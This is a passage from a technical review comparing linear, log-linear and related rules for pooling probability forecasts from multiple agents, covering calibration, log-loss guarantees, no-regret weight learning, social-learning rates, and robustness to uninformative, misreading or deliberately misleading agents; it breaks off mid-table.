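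Ranjan and Gneiting instead correct the linear pool by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, the simplest version has two equal parameters of at least 1 and moves pooled probabilities away from 50%. Setting both parameters to 1 changes nothing, while setting both to 3 turns 80% into 94.2%, almost exactly the value needed in the example. The system can estimate the parameters from past outcomes, and the method also works with uncalibrated agents. But a correction fitted while an agent was reliable may no longer suit the group once that agent becomes unreliable.

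Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from 50%, so it increases the error when the pool is on the wrong side. In the case of nine agents at 60% and one at 1%, where the answer was yes, the log-linear pool was 47.6%. Extremizing with γ = 2.5 lowers it to 44.1%, but raises the linear pool from 54.1% to 60.1%. The extremized log-linear pool is also no longer externally Bayesian, because its weights add up to γ instead of 1.

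A mistake that all the agents share is worse still. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) considers a system that asks a language model for the same numerical estimate many times and multiplies the resulting distributions without taking a root, which corresponds to γ = n. If the errors are independent and the system starts from a flat prior, the product is exactly the correct belief. But if the answers share a bias, the product concentrates around the wrong value as answers are added. For example, if each estimate has a standard deviation of 1 and a shared bias of 1, the product of 100 estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the truth is about ten standard deviations away. Repeated answers from one model share its systematic errors, so a system that counts them as independent evidence risks becoming confident in a wrong value.

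### Calibration with one bad agent

The example with two 80% forecasts shows what happens to calibration when only one agent changes. The first agent stays honest and reports 80% or 20%. The table gives the pools' expected calibration error, in percentage points, for several versions of the second agent:

| Second agent | Linear pool | Log-linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, reports 80% or 20% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
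| Underconfident, halves its log odds | 16.3 | 16.5 |
| Overconfident, doubles its log odds | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Uninformative, always reports 50% | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| Uninformative, reports 95% or 5% at random | 22.5 | 29.1 |

An overconfident agent makes both pools better calibrated here, because its overconfidence partly offsets the pools' underconfidence. The expected log loss also falls from 0.43 to 0.40 for both pools. If both agents doubled their log odds, both pools would be perfectly calibrated.

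The log-linear pool is better calibrated when the uninformative second agent reports 50%, reflecting its ignorance, but the linear pool is better calibrated when that agent is baselessly confident. In both cases, either pool does worse than the first agent alone, which would have zero error.

### Two guarantees on log loss

Bounds on log loss can hold for any reports at all. To get one for the log-linear pool, take minus the logarithm of its formula at the answer x that turns out to be true:

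−ln G(x) = w₁[−ln p₁(x)] + … + wₙ[−ln pₙ(x)] + ln Z

A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so Z is at most one and ln Z is at most zero. The log-linear pool's loss is therefore never greater than the weighted average of the agents' losses.

The linear pool has the same guarantee, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer the log-linear pool. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove it for a family of rules called power means, which raise each probability to a power r, average the results, take the r-th root and rescale. The linear pool is the case r = 1, and the log-linear pool is the limit as r approaches 0. The guarantee holds for every r from 0 to 1 and can fail for any other value.

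The bound based on average loss is also weak protection against a bad agent. If one of n agents gives the truth a probability of ε, it adds ln(1/ε)/n to the average loss, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

The linear pool has a second guarantee. With equal weights, L(x) is the sum of the agents' probabilities divided by n, so it is at least pᵢ(x)/n for every agent i. Taking logarithms,

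−ln L(x) ≤ −ln pᵢ(x) + ln n

The linear pool's loss never exceeds the best agent's by more than ln n, which is about 2.3 for ten agents. This holds even if the other nine give the truth a probability of zero. If one agent in ten is bad and the other nine agree, the extra loss is at most ln(10/9), or about 0.11.

Here are the losses when nine agents give the truth 99% and the tenth gives it less:

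| Tenth agent's report | Average loss of the agents | Log-linear pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| one in a million | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 4.61 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 23.0 | 18.9 | 0.12 |

The log-linear pool does better in the first three rows, but its worst case is unlimited.

A system can make the linear pool's protection much stronger over a series of questions by updating the weights. It starts with equal weights and, after each question, multiplies each agent's weight by the probability that agent gave to what happened, then rescales. The product of the pool's probabilities over the series then equals the average of the agents' own products, so the pool's total loss exceeds the best agent's by at most ln n. With ten agents and 1,000 questions, that is at most 0.0023 per question on average, whatever the other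 agents report.

### Matching the pool to the scoring rule

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) show that each way of scoring forecasts has its own natural pooling rule. For a yes/no question, their method calculates how much better each agent's forecast scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. It averages this difference across the agents and finds the forecast whose difference equals that average. With log loss, the difference for a forecast of p is ln p − ln(1 − p), which is the log odds, so the method averages log odds and gives the log-linear pool. With the Brier score, it is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, which is linear in p, so the method averages probabilities and gives the linear pool.

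The matched pool beats the agents' average score, which is the expected score of an agent picked at random, by the same amount whichever answer turns out to be true. No other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. Because the matched pool's improvement is constant, a forecast that guaranteed more would have to score better than the matched pool under every answer. An agent that believed the matched pool would then gain by reporting that forecast instead, which cannot happen under either scoring rule.

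For the two agents who report 0.1% and 50%, the improvements over the average score are:

| Pool | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, event doesn't | Brier score, event happens | Brier score, event doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.42 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Log-linear | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.12 |

The negative number shows that the log-linear pool can do worse than the average agent on the Brier score, so the guarantee that it does at least as well holds only for log loss.

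Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice of score as a value judgement. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are very different under log loss but nearly the same under the Brier score. Someone who cares about that difference has a reason to pool log odds.

The theorem is algebraic, so it still holds when one agent is unreliable, but its guarantee is then much weaker. The guarantee is relative to the agents' average score, which one agent can make arbitrarily bad under log loss but can worsen by at most 1/n under the Brier score. The theorem also covers only the worst outcome for a given set of reports, while the linear pool's ln n bound covers the worst reports too. This is a reason to use the linear pool when a system is expected to be scored by log loss but some of its agents may be unreliable, even though the log-linear pool is the one matched to log loss.

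### Learning weights for the log-linear pool

A system that records its agents' forecasts could learn to give a bad agent less weight. The usual measure of success is regret, the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of questions T, the average regret per question approaches zero. When the score is bounded, as the Brier score is, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) show that a standard learning method keeps regret for the pool matched to that score to the order of √T. Log loss is unbounded, so this result doesn't cover the log-linear pool.

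Neyman and Roughgarden study this case in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*. The system must choose its weights before it sees the reports, because otherwise it could choose weights that reproduce another pooling rule, such as the linear pool.

A single uncalibrated agent can make vanishing regret impossible. Suppose two agents answer T questions, and the system gives the first agent a weight w of at least one half. On the first question, an adversary makes that agent give the true answer a probability of e^(−T), while the second agent gives it 50%. The log-linear pool then gives the true answer a probability of about e^(−wT), for a loss of at least about T/2. The second agent answers every later question perfectly, so putting all the weight on it from the start would have produced a total loss of only 0.69. The system's regret is therefore at least about T/2, even if it never makes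 another mistake. Over 1,000 questions, that one report adds at least about 500 to the regret. If the system instead starts with more weight on the second agent, the adversary can swap the agents' roles.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that every agent is calibrated. They justify this partly by pointing to studies that found modern neural networks to be calibrated when trained on log loss. The adversary can still choose how much each agent knows and how the agents' errors are correlated, and can change both from question to question. But when a calibrated agent gives an answer a one-in-a-million chance, that answer is true only one time in a million. In general, the chance that an agent gave the true answer a probability of e^(−z) or less is at most e^(−z) times the number of possible answers. Huge losses are therefore so rare that they hardly affect the expected total.

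Their algorithm is a form of online mirror descent, a standard method for adjusting weights step by step. It starts with equal weights. After each question with true answer j, it calculates for each agent

gᵢ = −ln pᵢ(j) − Σ G(x)[−ln pᵢ(x)]

where the sum runs over all the answers x. The first term is the agent's actual log loss, and the sum is the loss that the pool would have expected the agent to have. An agent with a positive gᵢ did worse than the pool expected. For example, suppose an agent says 99% and the pool says 90%. If the answer is yes, gᵢ is −0.46, and if it is no, gᵢ is 4.1. The algorithm then sets the new weights so that

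new wᵢ^(α−1) = old wᵢ^(α−1) + ηgᵢ + c

Here α is a constant between 0 and 1/2, η is a small step size that shrinks roughly as 1/(√T ln T), and c makes the weights add up to one. Because the exponent α − 1 is negative, a larger gᵢ gives a smaller new weight.

The expected regret is at most of order √T log T. Ignoring the constant, that is about 0.09 per question after 10,000 questions and 0.014 after a million. The hard part of the proof is that an adversary can cause large losses by giving the best information to the agents with the smallest weights. Each such loss raises those agents' weights, however, which makes the tactic less effective the next time. Neyman and Roughgarden also show that no version of mirror descent with a fixed step size can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T.

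The same bound holds, with a different constant, for agents that aren't perfectly calibrated, as long as no agent understates an answer's probability by more than some fixed factor τ. This means that answers to which an agent gives probability p must be correct at most τp of the time.

This condition covers only some kinds of miscalibration. An agent that halves its log odds never understates an answer by more than a factor of about 1.2. An agent that adds 1.1 to its log odds understates "no" by at most a factor of 3. If an uninformative agent says 95% or 5% at random, the answers it gives 5% are right half the time, so τ = 10 is enough. But no fixed factor is enough for an agent that doubles its log odds, because the understatement grows as the evidence gets stronger. Such an agent turns a justified 1% into about 0.01%, a factor of 98, and a justified 0.1% into about one in a million, a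 factor of about 1,000.

Even a hostile agent meets the condition if the system clips its reports. With a floor of 0.1%, τ = 1,000 covers every possible agent, because no answer can happen more than 100% of the time, which is 1,000 times the floor. The log-linear pool can then learn to do almost as well, in the long run, as if it had used the best fixed weights from the start, and those may give the hostile agent a weight of zero. This guarantee offers less protection against an agent that builds up a good record over thousands of questions and then turns hostile, because it compares the pool only with fixed weights.

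## What is proved about learning speed when agents share beliefs repeatedly

Agents that pool their beliefs only once can't use later evidence to correct a bad report, but agents that keep observing and sharing can recover from one. Theorists therefore usually compare the rules by how fast the group learns the truth. The log-linear pool is never slower than the linear pool and is often much faster. A single uninformative agent that trusts mainly itself can make linear pooling very slow. The proofs assume that every agent is honest and interprets its own observations correctly. They also apply only to the long run, not to the first few rounds.

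### The model

In DeGroot's 1974 model, people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions. *Non-Bayesian social learning* (Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues, 2012) added a stream of private evidence. In the version Kayaalp and colleagues analyse, each agent first updates on a private observation and then pools its belief with its neighbours', as described earlier. One answer from a fixed set is true throughout. After observing s, an agent multiplies its belief in each answer x by f(s|x), the probability of s if x is true, and rescales so that its beliefs sum to 1.

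The pooled belief is the starting point for the next round. Agents share beliefs but never observations, and each agent knows only its own f. The pooling weights stay fixed, and each agent's weights add up to one.

The theorems require a chain of links from every agent to every other, and at least one agent that gives itself some weight. For every false answer, at least one agent's observations must be able to distinguish it from the truth, but no observation may rule out an answer completely. Each agent's observations are independent from round to round, but different agents' observations may be correlated.

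An uninformative agent in this model knows that its observations are useless, so updating on them doesn't change its relative belief in the true answer and a false one. An agent that reports 95% at random is different because it treats noise as evidence, and so has a false model.

### Why theorists turned to log-linear rules

A perfectly rational agent in such a network would have to avoid counting the same evidence twice, since its neighbours' beliefs partly reflect its own earlier reports and evidence that has already reached it by other routes. This is very hard, because the agent would have to remember every past belief and work out where each change came from.

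Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning*, asked which rule is left if agents give up only this bookkeeping. Under this simplification, which they call imperfect recall, an agent treats its neighbours' current beliefs as a full summary of what they know and ignores how they reached those beliefs. They add three conditions. Relabelling the answers must make no difference, an agent must raise its belief in an answer when a neighbour does, and an agent's relative belief in A and B must depend only on its neighbours' relative beliefs in A and B. The third condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

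Only one form of rule satisfies all four:

ln[new belief in A / new belief in B] = Σ aⱼ ln[pⱼ(A)/pⱼ(B)]

where the sum runs over the agent and its neighbours, and the aⱼ are positive constants. If the constants add up to one, this is the log-linear pool.

The linear pool violates the third condition. Suppose one agent gives A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, and another gives them 10%, 20% and 70%. The first agent considers A twice as likely as B, and the second considers B twice as likely as A. The linear pool gives A 25% and B 20%. If the second agent then lowers C to 10% and raises A to 30% and B to 60%, it still considers B twice as likely as A, but the linear pool now gives A 35% and B 40%. The log-linear pool gives A and B equal probabilities in both cases.

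The 2016 draft concludes that agents must use a log-linear rule if imperfect recall is their "only point of departure from Bayesian rationality", and it calls the linear rule a double deviation. The published version, *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2018), is more cautious and notes that Bayesian agents satisfy the three extra conditions when the network has certain structural properties. The theorem also needs at least three possible answers, because the third condition rules nothing out when there are only two. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the log-linear pool on yes/no questions.

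Molavi and colleagues show that learning depends on the constants adding up to one, although the theorem doesn't require this. If the sum is more than one, agents keep reinforcing their early evidence and may become certain of a false answer. If it is less than one, they never become certain of anything.

*Distributed Estimation and Learning over Heterogeneous Networks* (Rahimian and Jadbabaie, 2016) analyses a rule whose weights add up to two. The agents start with a fixed set of data and receive nothing more, yet their average log odds double every round. A group whose average log odds correspond to 52.5% reaches 99.8% after six rounds. The rule finds the answer that best fits the combined data, which is its purpose, but the confidence is baseless. If one agent's bad report makes the initial average favour the wrong answer, the group becomes just as certain of that answer.

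Weights that add up to one prevent this. Without new evidence, repeated log-linear or linear pooling settles on a single pool of the same type, which combines the original beliefs and weights each agent by its centrality.

### The log-linear learning rate

To find how fast belief in one false answer disappears, we can follow each agent's log-belief ratio λ, the logarithm of its belief in the true answer divided by its belief in the false one. An observation s adds

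x = ln[f(s|true)/f(s|false)]

to the agent's ratio. Log-linear pooling then replaces each ratio with a weighted mean. If aⱼₖ is the weight that agent j gives agent k, a full round is

new λⱼ = Σ aⱼₖ(λₖ + xₖ)

This equation is linear, so we can track each observation separately. Over many rounds of averaging, an observation by agent k spreads through the network until it contributes πₖxₖ to every agent's ratio, where πₖ is agent k's centrality. The centralities add up to one and satisfy πₖ = Σ πⱼaⱼₖ, so an agent is central if central agents give it weight.

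The average value of xₖ is the KL divergence Dₖ between agent k's observations under the true answer and under the false one. By the law of large numbers, every agent's ratio therefore grows in the long run by

ρ(log-linear) = π₁D₁ + … + πₙDₙ

per round. As belief in the true answer approaches 100%, belief in the false one shrinks at the same rate.

An uninformative agent has D = 0, so it lowers the group's rate only by taking up weight that informative agents could have had. Molavi and colleagues point out that if there are several false answers, the one with the lowest rate determines how fast the group learns. The same formula covers agents that observe only occasionally, and Rahimian and Jadbabaie show that an agent with a new observation in half the rounds contributes half as much as it would with one in every round.

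For example, suppose each agent's observation points to the right answer 80% of the time. Then D = 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln(1/4) = 0.83. Ten such agents with equal weights learn at a rate of 0.83, the same as one agent alone. Someone who saw all ten independent observations each round would learn at 8.3. The group is underconfident because the log-linear pool divides the evidence by ten. But if everyone starts with equal belief in each answer, this division doesn't change which answer is ahead, so the group always favours the same answer as that observer.

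The formula also shows how repeated exchange limits the damage from a single extreme report. In the earlier example, one report of 10⁻²⁰ pulled a log-linear pool of ten agents from 99% down to 38%. In a network where each agent has a centrality of 10%, the same report eventually lowers everyone's log-belief ratio by about 4.6. At a rate of 0.83 per round, the group recovers that loss in five or six rounds. The group cannot recover from a report of exactly zero, because no later evidence can raise the answer's probability above zero.

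### The linear learning rate

The linear pool is harder to analyse, except when a central server pools the beliefs and sends the result back to everyone. Suppose the server has become nearly certain of the truth, and let μ be its small remaining belief in a false answer. Let rₖ = f(s|false)/f(s|true) be the likelihood ratio for agent k's next observation. Agent k's updated belief in the false answer is then about μrₖ, and the linear pool is about μ × Σ πₖrₖ, where πₖ is the server's weight for agent k. Kayaalp and colleagues prove that the long-run rate is the average fall in the logarithm:

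ρ(linear) = −E[ln(π₁r₁ + … + πₙrₙ)]

The log-linear rate in the same notation is −E[π₁ ln r₁ + … + πₙ ln rₙ]. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a weighted mean is at least the weighted mean of the logarithms, so the linear rate cannot exceed the log-linear rate. The two rates are equal only if all the agents have the same likelihood ratio in every round, as they do when they all see the same data.

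Conflicting observations show most clearly why the gap exists. With 80% reliable observations, r is 1/4 when an observation points to the truth and 4 when it points to the false answer. If one agent sees the first kind and another sees the second, the log-linear pool cancels them out. The linear pool averages 1/4 and 4 to get 2.125, so belief in the false answer more than doubles, even though the two observations together favor neither answer.

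This table applies both formulas to a server that gives its agents equal weights. The informative agents all have independent observations that are 80% reliable:

| Group | Log-linear rate | Linear rate |
|---|---|---|
| One informative agent | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Two informative agents | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| One informative, one uninformative | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Ten informative agents | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Nine informative, one uninformative | 0.75 | 0.12 |

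Adding good agents slows linear pooling. When the truth produces the observations, the average value of r is exactly 1, so the mean over many independent agents is usually close to 1 and the logarithm of that mean is close to zero. With a hundred informative agents, the linear rate would be only about 0.01.

An uninformative agent slows learning proportionally more under the linear pool than under the log-linear pool. In the group of two, it cuts the linear pool's rate by two thirds and the log-linear pool's by half. In the group of ten, it cuts them by 15% and 10%. Most of the linear pool's disadvantage in the larger group is therefore present even when every agent is informative.

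For networks without a server, there is no simple formula for the learning rate under arithmetic averaging, because it depends on a long product of random matrices. Kayaalp and colleagues prove that the rate exists, is the same for all agents, and never exceeds the rate under geometric averaging. It is strictly lower whenever agents see different data and the network is connected well enough that its Dobrushin coefficient is below 1. This coefficient is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights of the two agents whose weights differ most. It is 0 if all agents use the same weights and 1 if some pair of agents has no source in common.

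### What the simulations show

Kayaalp and colleagues ran their experiments on networks of ten agents. In most experiments, the observations followed an exponential distribution with parameter 1 under the true answer and parameter β under the false one. The KL divergence is then β − 1 − ln β.

The first experiment compared a network in which each agent had two neighbours with one in which each had three. β varied from agent to agent between 0.025 and 2.25. Every agent had a centrality of 10%, which gives a log-linear rate of 0.7261 on both networks. The linear rate was much lower and differed between the two.

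The order of the steps also matters for linear pooling. If agents average their own updated beliefs with their neighbours' beliefs from the previous round, an earlier theorem shows that the linear rate is at most the agents' self-weight times the log-linear rate. With a self-weight of 5%, this limit is 0.036. In the simulation, agents that shared updated beliefs learned faster than that.

A different experiment, on a fully connected network with equal weights, produced a rate of about 0.0457 with linear pooling. The agents' observations appear to have been different from those behind the 0.7261 rate, so comparing the two would be a mistake. The paper doesn't restate β for this experiment, but every agent had β = 3 in the previous one, and a direct estimate with that value gives about 0.044, close to the reported rate. With β = 3, the log-linear rate is 2 − ln 3, or about 0.90, so log-linear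 pooling is roughly 20 times as fast. At those rates, belief in the false answer falls by a factor of 100 in about five rounds with log-linear pooling and about 100 rounds with linear pooling.

In the other simulations, learning with linear pooling slowed as the number of neighbours rose from two to six. It sped up as the agents' observations became more correlated, and it was as fast as with log-linear pooling when the observations were identical.

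### Learning speed and errors

A faster rate doesn't guarantee that the group is less likely to favour the wrong answer at a given moment, because the rate ρ is an average and the actual change in belief varies from round to round. Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2023) studied this for a central server in *On the Fusion Strategies for Federated Decision Making*. After t rounds, the log-belief ratio is approximately normal, with mean ρt and standard deviation σ√t, where σ measures the variation between rounds. The chance of favouring the false answer therefore depends on ρ/σ.

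In the example with two 80% reliable agents, ρ/σ is 1.06 for the log-linear pool and 0.55 for the linear pool, so the log-linear pool is not only faster but also makes fewer errors. The paper's simulations show the same pattern, but the paper doesn't prove it in general. It does hold when the server gives equal weights to agents with independent observations, because log-linear pooling then has the lowest possible error probability.

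Learning speed alone can mislead when agents' observations are correlated. In one simulation, ten agents received normally distributed observations, first independent and then with a correlation of 0.95. The log-linear rate was 0.5 both times, while the linear rate rose sharply with the correlation. But ten highly correlated observations contain much less information than ten independent ones. The log-linear rate doesn't reflect this loss, which instead increases σ and makes errors more frequent. Log-linear pooling made fewer errors than linear pooling in both cases.

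### The inept agent

A central server decides how much weight each agent gets, but in a network an agent can give itself most of the weight in its own pool. This lets an uninformative agent do far more harm under linear pooling, an effect Kayaalp and colleagues call the "inept agent phenomenon".

Suppose an uninformative agent keeps 95% of the weight for itself. Its observations never lower its belief in the false answer, and after linear pooling it still holds at least 95% of its previous belief. That belief can therefore shrink by at most 5% per round. If it starts at 50%, it is still at least 3.8% after 50 rounds, however good everyone else's evidence is. The other agents give this agent some weight, directly or through intermediaries, so in the long run their beliefs can't shrink any faster. The general bound, for any agent k with self-weight aₖₖ, is

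ρ(linear) ≤ Dₖ − ln aₖₖ

With Dₖ = 0 and aₖₖ = 0.95, the whole network's rate is at most 0.051. An agent whose observations are only slightly informative has almost the same effect.

Under log-linear pooling, the same agent costs the group only its own share of the rate. For this to be a small cost, its centrality must be small, and the agent's self-confidence makes that harder to achieve. If every other agent gives it a weight of b, its centrality is b/(0.05 + b). The table assumes that all the others have 80% reliable observations:

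| Weight from each other agent | Inept agent's centrality | Log-linear rate | Linear rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.82 | at most 0.051 |
| 1% | 17% | 0.69 | at most 0.051 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.42 | at most 0.051 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.17 | at most 0.051 |

An agent that gets only 1% of everyone else's weight still ends up with a sixth of the influence, because it puts nearly all of its own weight on its own belief. To make its centrality negligible, the others have to be very sceptical of it, which requires knowing which agent to distrust. Under linear pooling, the cap remains unless they give that agent no weight at all.

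Kayaalp and colleagues also simulated this with the ten agents from their first experiment, one of which was already uninformative, after making a second one uninformative. They then raised every agent's self-weight in four steps while keeping all the centralities at 10%. The log-linear rate stayed the same at every step. By the formula it was about 0.707, compared with 0.726 before the second agent was made uninformative. The linear rate fell drastically as self-weight rose. Because all ten self-weights rose together, the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of the inept agent's own self-weight, as the bound does.

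This is the strongest theoretical argument for log-linear pooling when one agent is unreliable, but it covers only one kind of unreliability. The inept agent never invents evidence. It updates correctly on useless observations, so it is only slow to change its mind. According to the paper, linear pooling "can be more robust against adversarial attacks" because it doesn't let one agent veto an answer. For the same reason, log-linear pooling requires every agent to give the true answer some probability at the outset, while linear pooling requires only one agent to do so.

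### Mixed and changing rules

Agents from different developers might not all use the same pooling rule. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) proves that such agents can still learn the truth with probability one. The theorem covers the power means from the previous section with any exponent from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the linear pool), and each agent can use a different exponent and change it over time. Molavi and colleagues had already found rules outside this range with which agents can become certain of a false answer or almost never learn the true one.

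The theorem assumes that the network of who listens to whom stays fixed and that the agents' observations are independent of one another. Agents may give less attention to others over time, provided that their attention fades more slowly than 1/t. They must also set any rule changes in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover a system that reduces an agent's weight after a run of bad forecasts.

Oukaci and colleagues also show that every rule in their class is equivalent to a log-linear pool whose weights depend on the agents' current beliefs. This helps to explain the inept agent's power. Suppose nine agents have reduced their belief in a false answer to 0.01%, while a tenth still gives it 10%. An equally weighted linear pool gives about 1%. A log-linear pool would give the same result only if the tenth agent had 66% of the weight. The linear pool therefore shifts influence towards whoever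 is slowest to abandon a false answer. Oukaci and colleagues warn that a rule that gives more weight to the least informed members could also magnify the mistakes of an agent that is misinformed or trying to manipulate the group.

If agents' attention to others gradually fades to zero, one uninformative agent is enough under linear pooling to make the whole network learn more slowly than at any exponential rate. Under harmonic pooling, every agent instead learns at least as fast as the best-informed one would alone. A minimum-based rule achieves a similar speed.

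Oukaci and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated committee of two engineers, two economists and two managers judging whether a project is viable. The engineers can detect only technical problems, the economists can detect only excessive costs, and the managers have weak evidence about both. For each kind of problem, the best-informed members have a KL divergence of 0.34, while the committee's average is 0.12. All the groups in 300 simulated runs moved towards the truth. Those that switched to harmonic pooling after ten rounds lost their remaining doubt faster than those that kept their original rules, although the switch gave them no new evidence.

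Under any rule in this class, the group's average gain per round is also limited to the log evidence from whichever agent's observation favours the truth most. For ten agents with 80% reliable observations, that limit is about 1.39, whereas an observer with all ten observations would gain 8.3. The limit comes from averaging beliefs with weights that add up to one, so agents that shared their evidence directly could exceed it. Oukaci and colleagues, however, present it as a limit on any form of social interaction.

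Judged by learning speed alone, harmonic pooling is better than log-linear pooling, but it gains its speed by giving even more influence to very low probabilities, which is safe only when those probabilities are justified. In the earlier example, with nine agents at 99% and the tenth at one in a million, linear pooling gave 89.1% and log-linear pooling gave 94.0%. Harmonic pooling gives 0.09% after rescaling.

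## What is proved when one agent keeps misleading the others

The learning rates in the previous section assume that every agent reads its observations correctly. An agent can break this assumption by listening to the others but misreading its own observations, which adds false evidence every round and pushes the group by the same average amount each time. It can also ignore the others and repeat the same wrong report, which pulls the group harder the further the group moves from that report.

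Published theorems cover parts of the first case. They give an exact condition for log-linear pooling, and results for linear pooling when every agent misreads its evidence. The comparisons below of the two rules, and all the figures for an agent that ignores the others, are direct calculations, not published results.

### An agent that listens but misreads its evidence

Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, studied networks that use log-linear pooling to choose between two answers. Their misleading agents receive genuine observations, don't know which answer is true, and pool beliefs like everyone else. They differ only in updating with false likelihoods, meaning wrong probabilities for what they would observe under each answer. This lets them "blend in". The mathematics is the same if someone else corrupted an agent's model or if the model is just bad.

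An honest agent k adds evidence Dₖ per round, the KL divergence from before. A misleading agent adds false evidence

Fₖ = average of ln[f̂(s|false)/f̂(s|true)]

where f̂ is its false model and the average runs over the observations s that it really receives. If πₖ is each agent's centrality, the theorem compares two sums:

sum of πₖDₖ over honest agents, and sum of πₖFₖ over misleading agents.

If the first sum is larger, every agent's belief in the truth approaches 100% with probability one. If the second is larger, every agent becomes certain of the falsehood. The theorem doesn't cover an exact tie.

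As with the log-linear learning rate, this holds because only the sign of the centrality-weighted total matters in the long run. The earlier assumptions about the network and the agents' initial beliefs still apply. The false model must also give every observation at least a small fixed probability under each answer, which rules out a veto.

False evidence can also be written as a difference between two KL divergences:

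F = D(data‖model of the truth) − D(data‖model of the falsehood)

Misreading is therefore harmful in the long run only if the real observations fit what the agent expects to observe under the false answer better than what it expects under the true one. Otherwise F is negative, and the agent still pushes the group towards the truth.

### How large an error log-linear pooling can absorb

Suppose ten agents have equal centrality and nine of them each add 0.5 of honest evidence per round. Their weighted total is 0.45, so the tenth must supply more than 4.5 of false evidence per round to mislead the group. Each honest agent's observation is 1.6 times as likely under the truth as under the falsehood, while the tenth agent's must appear more than 90 times as likely under the falsehood as under the truth.

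An agent that receives 80% reliable observations but confuses the two answers supplies 0.83 of false evidence per round, well short of 4.5. It would reach 4.5 only if it also treated those observations as more than 99.9% reliable.

The margin disappears if the misreading agent is central. In the previous section, an agent that gave itself 95% weight and received 5% from each of the others had a centrality of 50%. That agent would need only 0.5 of false evidence against nine agents with 0.5 of evidence each, so the simple mix-up would be enough.

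A deliberate adversary can mislead the others more effectively than a mix-up can. Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2020), in *Social Learning Under Inferential Attacks*, state that a single adversary can always mislead the network if its real observations are informative, its false model can assign low enough probabilities, and it knows how much weighted evidence the honest agents would supply under each answer. It needs to know this for each answer because it doesn't know which one is true. Without that knowledge, it can only choose the false model that does the most damage on average, which may not be enough to mislead the network.

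### The same agent under linear pooling

Under linear pooling, when the central server is nearly certain of the truth, each round multiplies its small remaining belief in the falsehood by the weighted mean of the agents' likelihood ratios r. Kayaalp and colleagues proved their rate formula for agents that read evidence correctly, but this multiplication follows from the updating and pooling rules alone, so it also holds when an agent misreads evidence.

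To keep the arithmetic simple, we replace each agent's random observations with their average. The nine honest agents then have r = e^(−0.5) = 0.61 every round. If the tenth supplies 2 of false evidence, its r is e² = 7.4, and the mean is

0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 7.4 = 1.28

A small belief in the falsehood therefore grows by 28% per round, and the group can't become certain of the truth. With log-linear pooling, the group still learns at a rate of 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25.

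The table shows the outcome for other amounts of false evidence:

| False evidence per round | Log-linear pooling | Linear pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | learns the truth at 0.45 | learns the truth at 0.44 |
| 1 | learns the truth at 0.35 | learns the truth at 0.20 |
| 1.5 | learns the truth at 0.30 | learns the truth at 0.006 |
| 2 | learns the truth at 0.25 | settles at 89% for the truth |
| 4 | learns the truth at 0.05 | settles at 76% |
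| 5 | becomes certain of the falsehood | settles at 75% |

With linear pooling, the group stops reaching certainty when the strength of the false evidence reaches about 1.5, a third of the 4.5 beyond which log-linear pooling fails completely. But the linear group's belief in the truth never settles below 74.6%, however strong the false evidence becomes.

Both results for linear pooling hold because one agent can keep the group's belief in an unlikely answer from vanishing. The misreading agent does this for the falsehood when the group is nearly certain of the truth. If the group is instead nearly certain of the falsehood, the honest agents preserve belief in the truth, since their updates alone multiply that small belief by 0.9 × e^0.5 = 1.48 per round.

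This protection is no longer guaranteed if each honest agent adds less than about 0.105 of evidence per round. That multiplier then falls below one, and a strong enough misreading agent can make the linear group certain of the falsehood too. If each honest agent adds 0.1 per round, the misreading agent would need about 2.9 of false evidence, compared with 0.9 under log-linear pooling.

### Why linear pooling is more fragile with random observations

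Using average evidence makes linear pooling look better than it is. If all ten agents instead receive independent, random observations that are 80% reliable, and the tenth confuses the two answers, the group learns at a rate of 0.9 × 0.83 − 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.67 under log-linear pooling. Under linear pooling, the full formula, −E[ln(mean of r)], gives a rate of −0.12, so a small belief in the falsehood tends to grow. One agent's mix-up is then enough to stop the group from becoming certain, and the group's belief in the truth hovers around 90%.

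The group has so little protection because a correct reader's likelihood ratio averages exactly one. A single agent whose ratio averages more than one can therefore mislead the group.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Imperfect Private Signal Structure*, used this average ratio to classify agents that misread evidence under linear pooling. In their model, each agent averages its own updated belief with its neighbours' previous beliefs. An agent that would find the truth on its own is "conservative" if its average ratio is below one and "radical" if it is above one. An agent that would on its own become certain of a falsehood is "negative".

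In their main example, an observation points to the truth 80% of the time. The table shows three ways of misreading it:

| What the agent believes about that observation | Type | Average ratio r | Evidence for the truth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% likely if true, 40% if false | conservative | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 90% likely if true, 10% if false | radical | 1.89 | 1.32 |
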